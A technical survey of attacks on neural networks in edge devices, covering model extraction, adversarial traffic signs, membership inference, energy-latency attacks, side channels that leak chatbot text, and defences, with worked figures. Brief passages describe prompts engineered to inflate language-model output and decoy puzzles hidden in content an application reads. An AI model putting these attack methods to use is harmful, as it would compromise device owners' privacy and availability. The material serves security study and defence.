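As far as the published sizes allow a comparison, the largest network that anyone has completely recovered from queries alone is still the one from 2020, with about 100,000 parameters. ResNet-50 has about 250 times as many. In the six years since, researchers have extended these attacks to deeper networks, convolutional networks and cases where the attacker sees only the output labels, but all the networks they recovered were small.

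Numerical precision is probably a bigger obstacle on edge devices than size. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic and inputs that the attacker can set to any value. An accelerator such as the Edge TPU calculates with 8 bits, so the output changes in small jumps, and every jump looks like a kink. The attacker can't make very small changes to the input either, because a pixel has only 256 levels. Carlini and colleagues expect that later work can relax many of their assumptions. Later work has already relaxed those about the architecture and the scores, but none of the experiments above shows that the attack works with 8-bit arithmetic. Training a student doesn't depend on precision in this way and is the more realistic threat to a commercial edge product.

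### Defending the model, and the replies

The simplest defence is to give less information in each answer. If the two-input model above rounded its probabilities to one decimal, the attacker would get 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and would calculate a first weight of about 1.7 instead of 2. He could counter this with more queries, placed where the rounded value jumps.

Showing only the label, the most restrictive option, makes exact extraction much harder but doesn't prevent it. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) assumed a known architecture and copied small convolutional networks with average pooling from labels alone. The copies made the same predictions as the originals throughout the evaluation. An attacker can also train a student model on the labels, although Tramèr and colleagues found this less effective than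 using scores.

Isakov and colleagues describe another defence, PRADA, which checks how a series of queries is distributed. An attacker chooses queries to extract as much information as possible, so they don't resemble ordinary use. PRADA detected every attack in its developers' tests without a false alarm. The attacker can evade it by mixing in dummy queries until the whole series looks ordinary. With nine dummies for each real query, the 27 hours in the table become about 11 days, which is still practical for an attacker who has the device.

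PRADA also suits a cloud service better than a device. A service can suspend a customer's account, but any passer-by could disable a camera that stops working after suspicious inputs. The camera would also have to store past queries where its owner can't erase them.

Watermarking helps a developer prove theft after it has happened. The developer trains the network to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and later tries these inputs on a suspected copy. According to Isakov and colleagues, watermarks can survive when a thief removes some of the weights or trains the network further. Li and colleagues found that their extracted copies also kept the watermarks, as one would expect from copies that reproduce the whole function. A student network trained only on ordinary pictures is less likely to learn the secret answers.

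Li and colleagues also found that the thief can add a hidden trigger that makes the copy misbehave while the watermark stays readable. The watermark then links the harmful copy to the original developer. A watermark is of no use while the thief keeps the copy private, for instance to prepare adversarial examples.

### Making the network err

An adversarial example violates integrity through the device's normal input. The best-known recipe is the gradient-sign method:

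x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. The method uses only the sign of each gradient value and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A linear model with 784 pixels shows why such small changes matter. Let every weight be 0.1 or −0.1, and let ε be 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is 0.028, 28 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so larger pictures give the attacker a greater advantage. Real networks aren't linear,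 but ReLU networks are linear in small regions, where the same reasoning roughly applies.

Calculating the gradient requires the weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. He can instead train a student, calculate the gradient on it and feed the resulting input to the original. Researchers call this transfer. In the linear example, if the student's weights have the right sign for 75% of the pixels, half of the full shift remains, because the wrong 25% cancel an equal number of right ones. With only 55% correct, the shift is still almost three times the random one. A mediocre copy can therefore be good enough for adversarial examples, so the limits on exact extraction from labels alone offer little protection against them.

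Transfer also defeats the defence of making the network's gradient useless, for example by rounding values inside it, because the attacker can take the gradient from his student instead. Isakov and colleagues cite work in which determined attackers beat networks with obscured gradients. Developers can also include adversarial examples in the training data, which helps mainly against the kinds of change they thought to include.

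### Traffic signs in real cars

An attacker outside the device has to change a physical object because he can't edit the image's pixels directly. The change must survive printing and still work across different distances, angles, lighting and camera processing. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) applied random variations to the sign during design so that the attack did not depend on one exact view. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, without access to the car's network. They claimed this was the first physical attack of its kind on a commercial classifier.

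Results from one car are weak evidence about others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems, using attacks that academic researchers had developed mostly on their own models. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems but didn't carry over to the rest. The overall success rate was much lower than expected from the earlier literature.

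The researchers identify one likely reason, a design common in current commercial systems that they call spatial memorization. Roughly, the system keeps a sign in memory once it has recognised it, instead of starting afresh with each video frame. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed in every frame, because the system needs only one correct reading. If the sign appeared in 20 frames and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of success in each, he would hide it completely only 12% of the time (0.9^20).

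Memory has the opposite effect for an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If he fools the network in only 10% of frames, he has about an 88% chance of causing at least one false reading in 20 frames. The real numbers will be less extreme because successive video frames resemble each other, and a system may require several readings before it accepts a sign. But the asymmetry remains, so success rates per picture don't reliably predict what happens in a car. The 2024 study therefore proposes new measures of success.

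The laboratory failures are good evidence that an attack on one network doesn't automatically work on a product containing another, but weaker evidence that the products are safe. The tests used existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about the memory can design a new attack that accounts for it.

### Finding out who was in the training data

If a clinic trained a network on its own patients' records, membership inference can reveal that somebody was a patient there. The attack relies on overfitting, where a network learns details of its training examples that don't hold for others. An overfitted network tends to give the correct label a higher score on its training examples than on other examples. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker submits a record whose label is known and concludes that it was in the training data if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold.

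Researchers score the attack on records whose membership status they know. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that he flags as members. If he flags 600 of 1,000 members and 400 of 1,000 non-members, he is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That average can overstate or understate the harm. If the 1,000 members are hidden among 100,000 candidates, the same attacker flags 600 members and 39,600 others, so only 1.5% of his accusations are correct. Another attacker might flag just 10 of the 1,000 members and no non-members. He scores 50.5% in the balanced test, hardly better than guessing, yet he has exposed ten people with near certainty. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is therefore the more informative measure of harm.

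Isakov and colleagues cite successful attacks on black-box networks by attackers who knew nothing about the training data. How well such attacks work on a given device depends heavily on how much the network overfits. A sign classifier trained on millions of varied pictures reveals less about its training data than a predictive keyboard that adapts to a few users. If the keyboard has memorised a password, the attacker may even recover it, rather than only learn whether it was in the training data.

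Most of the defences that Isakov and colleagues list either reduce overfitting or blur the output. To reduce overfitting, developers can randomly switch off neurons during training (dropout) or combine several networks. To blur the output, they can report fewer classes or round the probabilities. As with extraction, blurring doesn't stop an attacker who needs only the labels. The attacker can add noise to a record and measure how much it takes to change the label. Training examples tend to need more noise because they often lie further from the decision boundary.

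Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. The developer adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the resulting network. Formally, let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the randomised training procedure and S any set of possible networks. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^B · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a very small number and B is the privacy budget, which most authors write as ε. It follows that an attacker's true positive rate is at most e^B times his false positive rate, plus δ. With B = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, he can identify at most about 2.7% of the members. With B = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, and the formula no longer rules out anything at that rate.

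A smaller privacy budget requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy, and a small network on a cheap chip may have little accuracy to lose. The guarantee also applies to single records, so the budget for a person with 50 pictures in the training data is 50 times as large unless the developer treats them all as one record. Differential privacy also doesn't make the model harder to copy.

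## Can a neural network be denied service?

Isakov and colleagues claim that no input can slow down a feedforward network. This is true of the network's own arithmetic on hardware with a fixed schedule. It is false for many devices that contain such a network, because they also process the network's output, and how much processing that takes depends on the input image.

### Why a dense network takes a fixed time

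A network runs densely if the hardware carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, run this way, takes a million multiplications for any picture. An accelerator that does 1,000 multiplications per clock cycle always finishes the layer in 1,000 cycles. The attacker can't add work by sending a bigger picture, because the device first scales every picture to the same dimensions.

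However, a fixed number of cycles takes a fixed time only while the chip stays cool enough, because chips slow their clocks when they overheat. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used demanding inputs to heat graphics processors past that point, and sometimes crashed their drivers.

### Images that use more energy

A sponge example is an input of ordinary size that makes the hardware use as much energy or time as possible. For images, Shumailov and colleagues simulated an accelerator that skips multiplications by zero to save energy, then used the weights of well-known classifiers to find pictures that produce fewer zeros. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the energy per picture rose from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules, about 3%. The increases for the other classifiers were similar.

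The effect is small because the attack can only undo what the optimisation saves. In this simulation, zero-skipping saved 13% of the energy on ordinary pictures, so even a picture that produced no zeros would have used only 15% more. An attack could have a larger effect on the accelerator that Sze and colleagues reviewed, which saves 45% and would use 1.8 times as much energy without any zeros. The attacker may not need the weights. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks, derived from pictures with uniform surfaces, that worked about as well with far less computation.

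Spiking networks are more exposed because their neurons send only occasional pulses, and the hardware works mainly when a pulse arrives. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) presents inputs that cause 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations while preserving at least 98% of the predictions. Finding one such input can take four minutes on a data-centre processor, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026). A pattern computed once and applied to every input adds only 9 to 24%. For a gesture recogniser that runs once a second, that pattern would use an estimated 25.5 extra kilojoules a year, roughly the energy in two AA batteries. The estimate comes from a simple energy model of Intel's Loihi chip, not a measurement.

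An attacker who contributes to a network's training can make it waste energy on every input. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues did this by controlling a few of the training updates, as a participant in federated learning might. Energy use rose by up to 57% on a simulated accelerator, while accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. Repairing such a network may cost more than most users can afford.

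### Text that takes longer to process

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but seven with a single typing error. The model runs once for every token it writes, so the attacker also looks for text that makes the answer as long as possible. When the attacker had the model's weights, attack sentences raised the time for an English–German translation on an ordinary processor from 0.52 to 13.6 seconds and the energy from 23 to 782 joules. Sentences found on one model and tried on others typically used two to three times the resources of normal text.

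These results are consistent with the claim by Isakov and colleagues, which exempted recurrent networks, but they show how large that exception is. Gu and colleagues describe NMTSloth, an attack that lengthens a translation model's output by changing as little as one character of the input sentence. On a mobile device, the altered sentences drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones. The software's limit on output length also limits the attack. If a normal translation has 20 tokens and the limit is 500, the attacker can make the output at most 25 times as long. Of the 1,455 public translation models that Gu and colleagues checked, 1,370 had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens.

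The same attack works on chatbots. Engorgio, a method that needs the model's weights, finds prompts that make answers 2 to 13 times as long. On a phone that writes 10 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes 20 seconds, and one 13 times as long takes more than four minutes. If the manufacturer has adapted a public model, the attacker can prepare prompts on the original, and they still make the adapted model's answers about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The attacker also has to get the text into someone else's phone. OverThink does this by hiding decoy puzzles in public content that an application reads. The puzzles made reasoning models do up to 46 times as much work while still answering correctly.

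### Early exits and sleeping sensors

*A Panda?* (2020) presents DeepSloth, an attack that alters a picture so that none of an early-exit network's intermediate classifiers is confident enough to stop the computation. By the paper's measure, the attack removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits, and a more constrained version removed 5 to 45%.

In one test, the network's early layers ran on a device and the rest in the cloud. For the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average latency from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. For Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the latency rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. It started higher because the device already sent many ordinary pictures to the cloud. In both cases, the attacker can at most make the whole network run. A designer who allows enough time for that will miss no deadlines, but the device still loses the energy savings.

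Those savings are essential for a sensor that sleeps until a small network wakes a larger one. If its battery holds 10,000 joules and the small network draws 0.1 milliwatts, the battery lasts about three years. If the large network draws 100 milliwatts and an attacker keeps it awake, the battery is empty after 28 hours. The attacker may not need an adversarial example, since repeating whatever normally wakes the sensor would also work.

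### Flooding an object detector

Object detection is the clearest counterexample to the 2019 claim. A detector such as YOLO, a widely used family of networks, outputs thousands of boxes that might contain objects in a picture. The network itself can be purely feedforward and take the same time for every picture. But it usually outputs several boxes for each object, so most detectors then run non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, compares every pair, and keeps only the most confident of those that overlap strongly. If n boxes remain after the low-confidence ones are discarded, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

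Suppose a camera delivers 30 pictures a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds to process each. The network takes 20 milliseconds per picture, and a slow processor needs 10 nanoseconds to compare two boxes.

| Candidates | Pairs | Box filtering | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.05 ms | 20 ms |
| 1,600 | 1,279,200 | 12.8 ms | 32.8 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,498,500 | 45 ms | 65 ms |

With 3,000 candidates, the device can process only every other picture. If it queues the pictures instead of dropping them, it falls further behind with each one, and after ten seconds of the attack it is more than nine seconds late.

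A large slowdown in one stage can be harmless if that stage normally takes little of the total time. If a stage takes a fraction f of the total and an attacker slows it by a factor A, the whole pipeline slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). In this example, f is about 0.25% for the filtering stage, so filtering must become about 260 times slower before the device misses a deadline. Going from 100 to 3,000 candidates makes filtering 909 times slower, which is enough to miss it.

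*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a single perturbation designed to add phantom boxes to any picture while still letting the detector find real objects. A weak version produced about 9,000 candidate boxes and kept 77% of the original detections, while a stronger one produced 19,000 but kept only 18%.

In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) simplified the attack and measured it on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for edge devices. They used 1,000 photographs and a small YOLOv5 model whose weights they knew. The attack raised the median time per picture from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, and the median picture produced about 24,000 candidates. In a test of a whole processing pipeline, the rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 pictures a second. The same attack had much less effect on an A100, a data-centre processor, where the time rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

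These results work out to about 0.7 nanoseconds per pair on the Jetson, whose graphics processor compares many pairs at once. At that speed, the 3,000 candidates in the example would add only about 3 milliseconds, so the attack needs many more candidates there than on a device that filters boxes on its general-purpose processor.

### How well the flood works elsewhere

EVADE, an independent evaluation discussed by Gu and colleagues, tested four box-flooding attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not carry over between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The evaluators also estimated that no achievable number of candidates could push NMS past a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. That conflicts with the Jetson NX measurement, at least at the lower end of the range. Differences in hardware and NMS software probably explain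 the conflict, since EVADE's estimate came from timing NMS on synthetic boxes. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers three frames in 100 milliseconds, so a device could pass EVADE's test and still fall behind.

Newer detectors often don't use NMS, but the next stage can be attacked instead. On many devices that stage is a tracker, which matches the detector's boxes with objects from earlier frames. An attack called SlowTrack increased the average number of objects a tracker had to follow on a Jetson AGX Orin from about 20 to 1,678, which raised tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. False objects accumulate because the tracker keeps them in memory for several frames.

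*TrackFlood* (2026) tests the fixed-latency claim most directly, because it targets detectors without NMS. On the same type of Jetson, the detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal under attack, as Isakov and colleagues would have predicted, but the tracker slowed down. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, the pipeline with one common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and never missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, which are easier to notice, a pipeline with another tracker took up to 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

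### Denial of service from the circuit board

An attacker who can drive the wires on the circuit board can slow the network without a special input. Isakov and colleagues warn of fake memory accesses, which leave the memory bus less time for real ones. Suppose the bus carries 1 gigabyte a second and an accelerator with 8 MB of on-chip memory runs ResNet-50. The accelerator has to fetch about 17 MB of weights for each picture, which takes 17 milliseconds normally and 170 milliseconds if fake accesses take up 90% of the bus's time.

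Flooding the bus would slow a network that fits into on-chip memory much less, since its weights don't have to cross the bus again for each picture. Anyone with this level of access could also cut the power, so flooding the bus is mainly useful to an attacker who wants the device to appear to work while its alarms arrive too late.

### Late answers and useless answers

An attack that makes a device give a correct answer too late is a denial of service, and a faster chip would help. If the device answers on time but reports a thousand people who aren't there, or if an attacker has ruined its accuracy by flipping bits, the attack is an integrity violation, and a faster chip would not help.

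Box flooding often both slows the device and corrupts its output. Groundswell, another attack in the survey, raised the time per picture on a desktop computer from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, past the paper's limit of 30, but only 18% of the original detections survived. A stealthier setting preserved 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds, within the limit. SlowTrack reduced a standard tracking-accuracy score from 57 to 1. At least in these cases, an attack strong enough to delay the device also made its output nearly worthless, so the owner might notice it.

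An attack can also stop a device from working without adding computation. FreezeVLA uses an altered image to make robot-control models ignore further instructions, and succeeded 76% of the time on average. In another attack, short spoken phrases that sound like safety warnings make the robot halt. These attacks fit the 2019 definition of denial of service, although Gu and colleagues don't count them as latency attacks. Fixed latency doesn't protect against them.

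### Caps and their costs

The most reliable defence against flooding is a limit on the number of candidates passed to box filtering. In the example above, a cap of 1,000 would keep this step to 5 milliseconds. However, a crowded scene may legitimately exceed the cap. Software usually keeps the most confident candidates, and Overload works by raising the confidence of phantom boxes, so these may displace real ones. The device then responds on time but misses objects, which turns denial of service into an integrity violation.

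Limiting the number of boxes does little if the limit is applied too late. Lowering a common YOLO package's output limit from 300 boxes to 10 left only 6 to 8 boxes under attack, which protects the tracker from large numbers of new boxes. But the package applies this limit after NMS, so NMS is just as slow.

TrackShield limits the tracker's work before matching begins and removes likely phantom objects. Against SlowTrack on the Jetson AGX Orin, it reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield itself takes about a millisecond per frame. On ordinary video, a cautious setting lowered the tracking accuracy score by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57 to 15. TrackShield doesn't restore accuracy under attack, and its developers did not test it against an attacker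 who adapts to it.

Time limits work for any kind of network. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring the resources normal inputs use and stopping any run that exceeds a threshold. This protects a battery well, but it may also cut off a long legitimate sentence. In a car, an error message can't replace an answer, so the system needs either enough computing power for the worst case or a safe fallback, such as stopping. An attacker can still deny service if they can trigger the fallback at will.

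Developers can also train the detector to resist the flood. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), this training raised the rate under attack from 13 to 43 pictures a second on a Jetson Orin NX, enough for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Training doesn't guarantee a maximum processing time, though a fixed schedule can. Such a schedule always runs the full network and never skips a zero, so it gives up the energy savings that may have made a battery-powered product possible.

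### The claim restated

Isakov and colleagues were right that an input cannot change the number of operations in a dense feedforward network. But an assessment of denial of service should cover the whole device. An attacker can deny service through inputs if any step between the sensor and the final answer does more work for some inputs than for others, and the worst case exceeds the available time or energy. A plain image classifier with a fixed schedule is not vulnerable to this attack, but an object detector with uncapped non-maximum suppression (NMS) or tracking may be, even if its network is entirely feedforward. This condition covers only inputs that add computation, not those that mislead a robot into standing still.

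## What do timing, caches and stored files reveal?

A fixed schedule stops an attacker from slowing a feedforward network, but also gives the network a steady running time that the attacker can measure. In 2019, Isakov and colleagues knew of attacks that used timing or caches to find a network's architecture, but of none that obtained inputs or weights through software side channels. Researchers have since obtained both, though seldom on the small devices the 2019 scheme was meant for.

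### Running time narrows the candidates

Each layer requires a known amount of computation, so an attacker can estimate a network's size from its response time. Suppose an accelerator performs 500 billion multiply-accumulates a second. ResNet-50 needs 3.9 billion, which would take 7.8 milliseconds, so a device that answers in 4 milliseconds must be running a smaller network. Real chips also spend time moving data, so the attacker gets a better estimate by buying the same device and timing known networks on it.

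*Time to Leak* (2021) shows that timing can reveal which network is running on an edge accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. The attacker first builds timing profiles on one stick for networks from two well-known families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. The attacker can then identify the network on another stick from a single query with near-perfect success.

This attack recognises a network from a list, which won't include a developer's own design. Different designs can also take the same total time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, as do two layers that go from 1,000 values to 500 and back to 1,000. Isakov and colleagues describe an attack on unknown designs that trains many candidates until one matches the victim's latency and accuracy. The attacker first has to steal part of the training data, and they object that this removes much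 of the need to steal the architecture.

### Timing a single operation

An attacker who can time each operation separately learns much more. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) recovered weights this way from simple microcontrollers, including the 8-bit chip on the Arduino Uno hobby board. On these chips, ReLU takes longer for a negative number than for a positive one, so its running time reveals the sign of a neuron's sum.

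In one example, a neuron has 4-bit weights and a bias of 108. The attacker sets all inputs but one to zero and raises that one step by step from 0 to 255. For one input, the ReLU time changes when the input reaches 108. Biases in this format go no higher than 128, and a weight of −2 would need a bias above 214, so the weight must be −1 and the bias 108. For another input, the time changes at 36, so its weight is −108/36 = −3. Weights with the same sign as the bias never cause a change on their own. To find them, the attacker first uses an input with a known negative weight to push the sum below zero.

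Carlini and colleagues had to find these same switching points from tiny changes in a network's output. Low precision probably makes that search harder, but here it helps the attacker by leaving fewer values to tell apart. On a two-layer digit classifier, Maji and colleagues recovered the integer weights exactly and the floating-point weights with less than 1% error.

They also recovered the exact pixel values of pictures, even photographs, by combining two timings on the Arduino chip. On that chip, the time of a floating-point multiplication depends on the digits of both numbers, and the time to convert a pixel to floating point depends on how large its value is. The method was difficult on the other two chips they tested, where the conversion time revealed little or nothing about the pixel.

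All these timings were measured with an oscilloscope connected to the chip's power supply. By the 2019 definitions this is a physical side channel, even though the secret leaks through timing. An attacker who can see only when the device replies gets one number per picture, the total time of thousands of operations.

### When the chip skips zeros

Accelerators that skip multiplications by zero leak information through their total running time alone, because it depends on how many zeros the data produce. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that uses this time to predict a network's classification result.

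*FeatureBleed* (2026) describes a related leak in services that add stored data about a person before running the network. Records with different attributes, such as procedure codes, produce different numbers of zeros. ReLU increases the difference, and the hardware then finishes some records sooner, so an attacker can infer a private attribute from the response time. The effect appeared on AMX, the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors, and on an Nvidia A100. It persisted when the processor's clock frequency was locked, so changes in clock speed don't explain it.

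Attributes and classes are coarse information. Maji and colleagues show roughly how much detail zero-skipping can reveal if the attacker can time each pixel. The attacker learns which pixels are zero, which is enough to read a white digit on a black background but useless for an ordinary photograph.

### Counting blocks through the cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data a processor has used recently. Programs on the same processor often share it, and a program can tell from the time a read takes whether the data were in the cache. There are two common ways to spy on another program with this:

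- In Flush+Reload, the attacker and the victim share some memory, such as a code library that the operating system loads once for both. The attacker removes a piece of it from the cache, waits, and reads it again. If the read is fast, the victim has used that piece in the meantime.
- Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with his own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read them back. If the read is slow, the victim has displaced some of them. This method is noisier.

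Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, in *Cache Telepathy*, used both methods to work out the architecture of a network running on a general-purpose processor. Their attack relies on the way software libraries multiply large matrices. The library cuts each matrix into blocks that fit into the cache, and the attacker can look up the block size or work it out. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker watches the functions that copy blocks into place and records when each one runs.
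2. He counts the blocks along each side of the matrix. On the test machine, a full block had 512 rows in one dimension, and the library made the last two blocks equally small. If he counts five blocks and the last two take 75% of the normal time, the matrix has 3 × 512 + 2 × 384 = 2,304 rows.
3. He converts the matrix sizes into the layer's settings. For a convolutional layer, one side of a matrix is the number of filters. Another is the number of incoming channels times the square of the filter's width. If 64 channels come in and this side has 576 rows, then 576/64 = 9 and the filter is 3×3.
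4. He checks which layers fit together. If the sizes of two consecutive layers don't match, one doesn't feed directly into the other. An unusually long pause between multiplications suggests that the network is merging the outputs of two earlier layers.

The table shows how many architectures remained possible with each method and with two common libraries, OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL.

| What the attacker uses | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
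|---|---|---|
| No cache attack | 5.4 trillion | 6 × 10^46 |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

These counts treat repeated layers or modules as one and assume, for example, that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, so an unusual network would leave more candidates. Yan and colleagues also estimate the cost of training every remaining candidate, assuming each takes two days on a graphics processor at 3 dollars an hour. Training 16 candidates would cost about 2,000 dollars, 512 about 74,000 and 6,144 about 884,000. At that cost, the attack on ResNet-50 in the last row of the table has effectively failed.

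The failure occurs because MKL multiplies small matrices differently. With OpenBLAS too, the attacker gets only a range for some dimensions that are at most twice the block size. Networks designed for edge devices tend to have small layers, so the attack may work less well on them than on server networks. The experiments ran on a workstation with a Xeon processor. Liu and Srivastava (2020), in *GANRED*, claim that their later cache attack finds the exact structure rather than a shortlist, and that the effort grows only linearly with the number of layers.

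Many accelerators have no cache that another program can probe, so the cache attack applies mainly to phones, laptops and cameras that run the network on their CPU.

### Reading a chatbot's words from the cache

Language models on personal devices have made caches more revealing. A cache can show which memory addresses a program has used, and these often reveal the text a language model is handling, because the model looks up each token at its own place in a table. *I Know What You Said* (2025) presents an attack that observes these lookups on the main processor, so it works even if a graphics processor does the rest of the computation. The attacker sees the answer's tokens in order because the model generates them one at a time, but sees the prompt's tokens scrambled because the model processes them together.

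Earlier attacks of this kind needed specific set-ups, such as a model that runs partly on the main processor. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) targets a step that every language model needs, which is converting the numbers it produces back into text. The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the shared conversion code to learn when a token is due, then uses Prime+Probe on the 64 sections of the processor core's innermost cache for about 15 microseconds.

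A classifier that guessed the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time, because tens of thousands of tokens share 64 sections. But the same token leaves a similar trace each time, so the attacker can sort the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces, then train a second language model to turn sequences of groups into plausible text.

Weiss and colleagues tested this on an Intel laptop and an Intel desktop. A language model judged that 57 to 87% of the reconstructed general answers and 60 to 93% of the medical ones had the same meaning as the originals. The judging was lenient, and one accepted reconstruction had turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. Up to 58% of the general answers met a stricter standard, a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. That is still a serious leak for someone who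 runs a model at home to keep medical questions private.

The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, and the program must be able to send prompts to the model to learn which traces belong to which tokens. The processor must also be able to run two programs on one core at the same time. Laptop and desktop processors commonly can, but few phone or camera processors can.

### Data left in a graphics processor

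*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a simpler way to read a chatbot's answers. Graphics processors have a small, fast region called local memory, and some don't clear it between programs. A program of fewer than ten lines can copy whatever is left there.

The demonstration ran on a desktop graphics card, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, where each copy yielded about 5.5 MB. The attacker first collects fragments of weights and uses them to identify the model, which has to be public. He then downloads the complete model, which gives him the last layer's weights. At 128 MB, they would be too large to steal. The input to that layer is only 4 KB and fits entirely into local memory. He waits for the last layer to run, copies its input, does the multiplication himself and gets the next token of the answer.

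The stolen text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to understand. Sorensen and Khlaaf made the attack easier by replacing the chatbot software's multiplication routine with a more conventional one that keeps the whole input in local memory.

The same leak existed on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and two phones with Qualcomm chips, but Sorensen and Khlaaf only read test values on these devices and did not reconstruct a chat. They couldn't run the spying app in the background, so it worked only when it was next to the victim's app on the screen or when the user switched quickly between the two. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and AMD was still investigating.

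### Power readings without instruments

Many processors measure their own power use and report it to software. *DeepTheft* (2023) uses RAPL, the energy counters in Intel and similar processors, to recover the architecture of large networks. The attack targets cloud services and doesn't recover weights.

The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes a later attack that used the same counters to recover all of a network's parameters. It found out which neurons were active from the power consumption of ReLU, then calculated the parameters from that. The network was running in an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the system). The survey also describes an attack that needed no special privileges and identified a network's architecture from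 the power readings of an Nvidia graphics processor.

An attacker can read the counters from anywhere, as long as his program runs on the machine. The attack therefore fits better under software side channels than under physical side channels, where the 2019 scheme puts power analysis.

### Does the 2019 statement still hold?

| Attack | What it recovered | Hardware | Edge device? |
|---|---|---|---|
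| *Time to Leak* | Architecture, from a known list | Neural Compute Stick 2 | Yes |
| Maji and colleagues | Weights and inputs | Microcontrollers | Yes, but with an oscilloscope |
| Yan and colleagues | Shortlist of architectures | Xeon workstation | No |
| *FeatureBleed* | Private attributes | Intel and Nvidia server chips | No |
| Weiss and colleagues | Approximate text of answers | Intel laptop and desktop | Yes, if it runs the user's own model |
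| Sorensen and Khlaaf | Text of answers | AMD desktop graphics card | Yes, on the same condition |
| *DeepTheft* | Architecture | Intel-type processors in the cloud | No |
| Counter attack on SGX | All weights | Intel processor with an enclave | Not shown |

The statement by Isakov and colleagues described the literature of 2019 and is now out of date, because attacks using only software have revealed both private data and weights. Their reasoning has held up better for a camera or sensor that runs a dense network on a fixed-schedule accelerator. None of the attacks in the table took weights or pictures from such a device without instruments.

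Most of the new leaks come from token tables, uncleared memory and skipped zeros. These lie outside the network's dense arithmetic, as do most of the weaknesses that denial of service exploits. The attack on the enclave is the exception, because it exploits the power that the network's own computation draws.

Isakov and colleagues also expected software side channels to matter less at the edge, where a device usually has one user. But one user can run programs from different parties on the same processor. If a laptop owner installs a plug-in and a private chatbot, for example, the plug-in's developer may be the attacker.

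### Copying the model file

Often the attacker doesn't need a side channel. An app that runs a network on a phone usually contains the model as a file, and the phone's owner can unpack the app and copy the file. The 2019 grid has no column for this kind of access, because the attacker isn't using the app's normal interface, measuring side effects or touching the circuit board. LeftoverLocals belongs here too, since the attacker reads the data directly.

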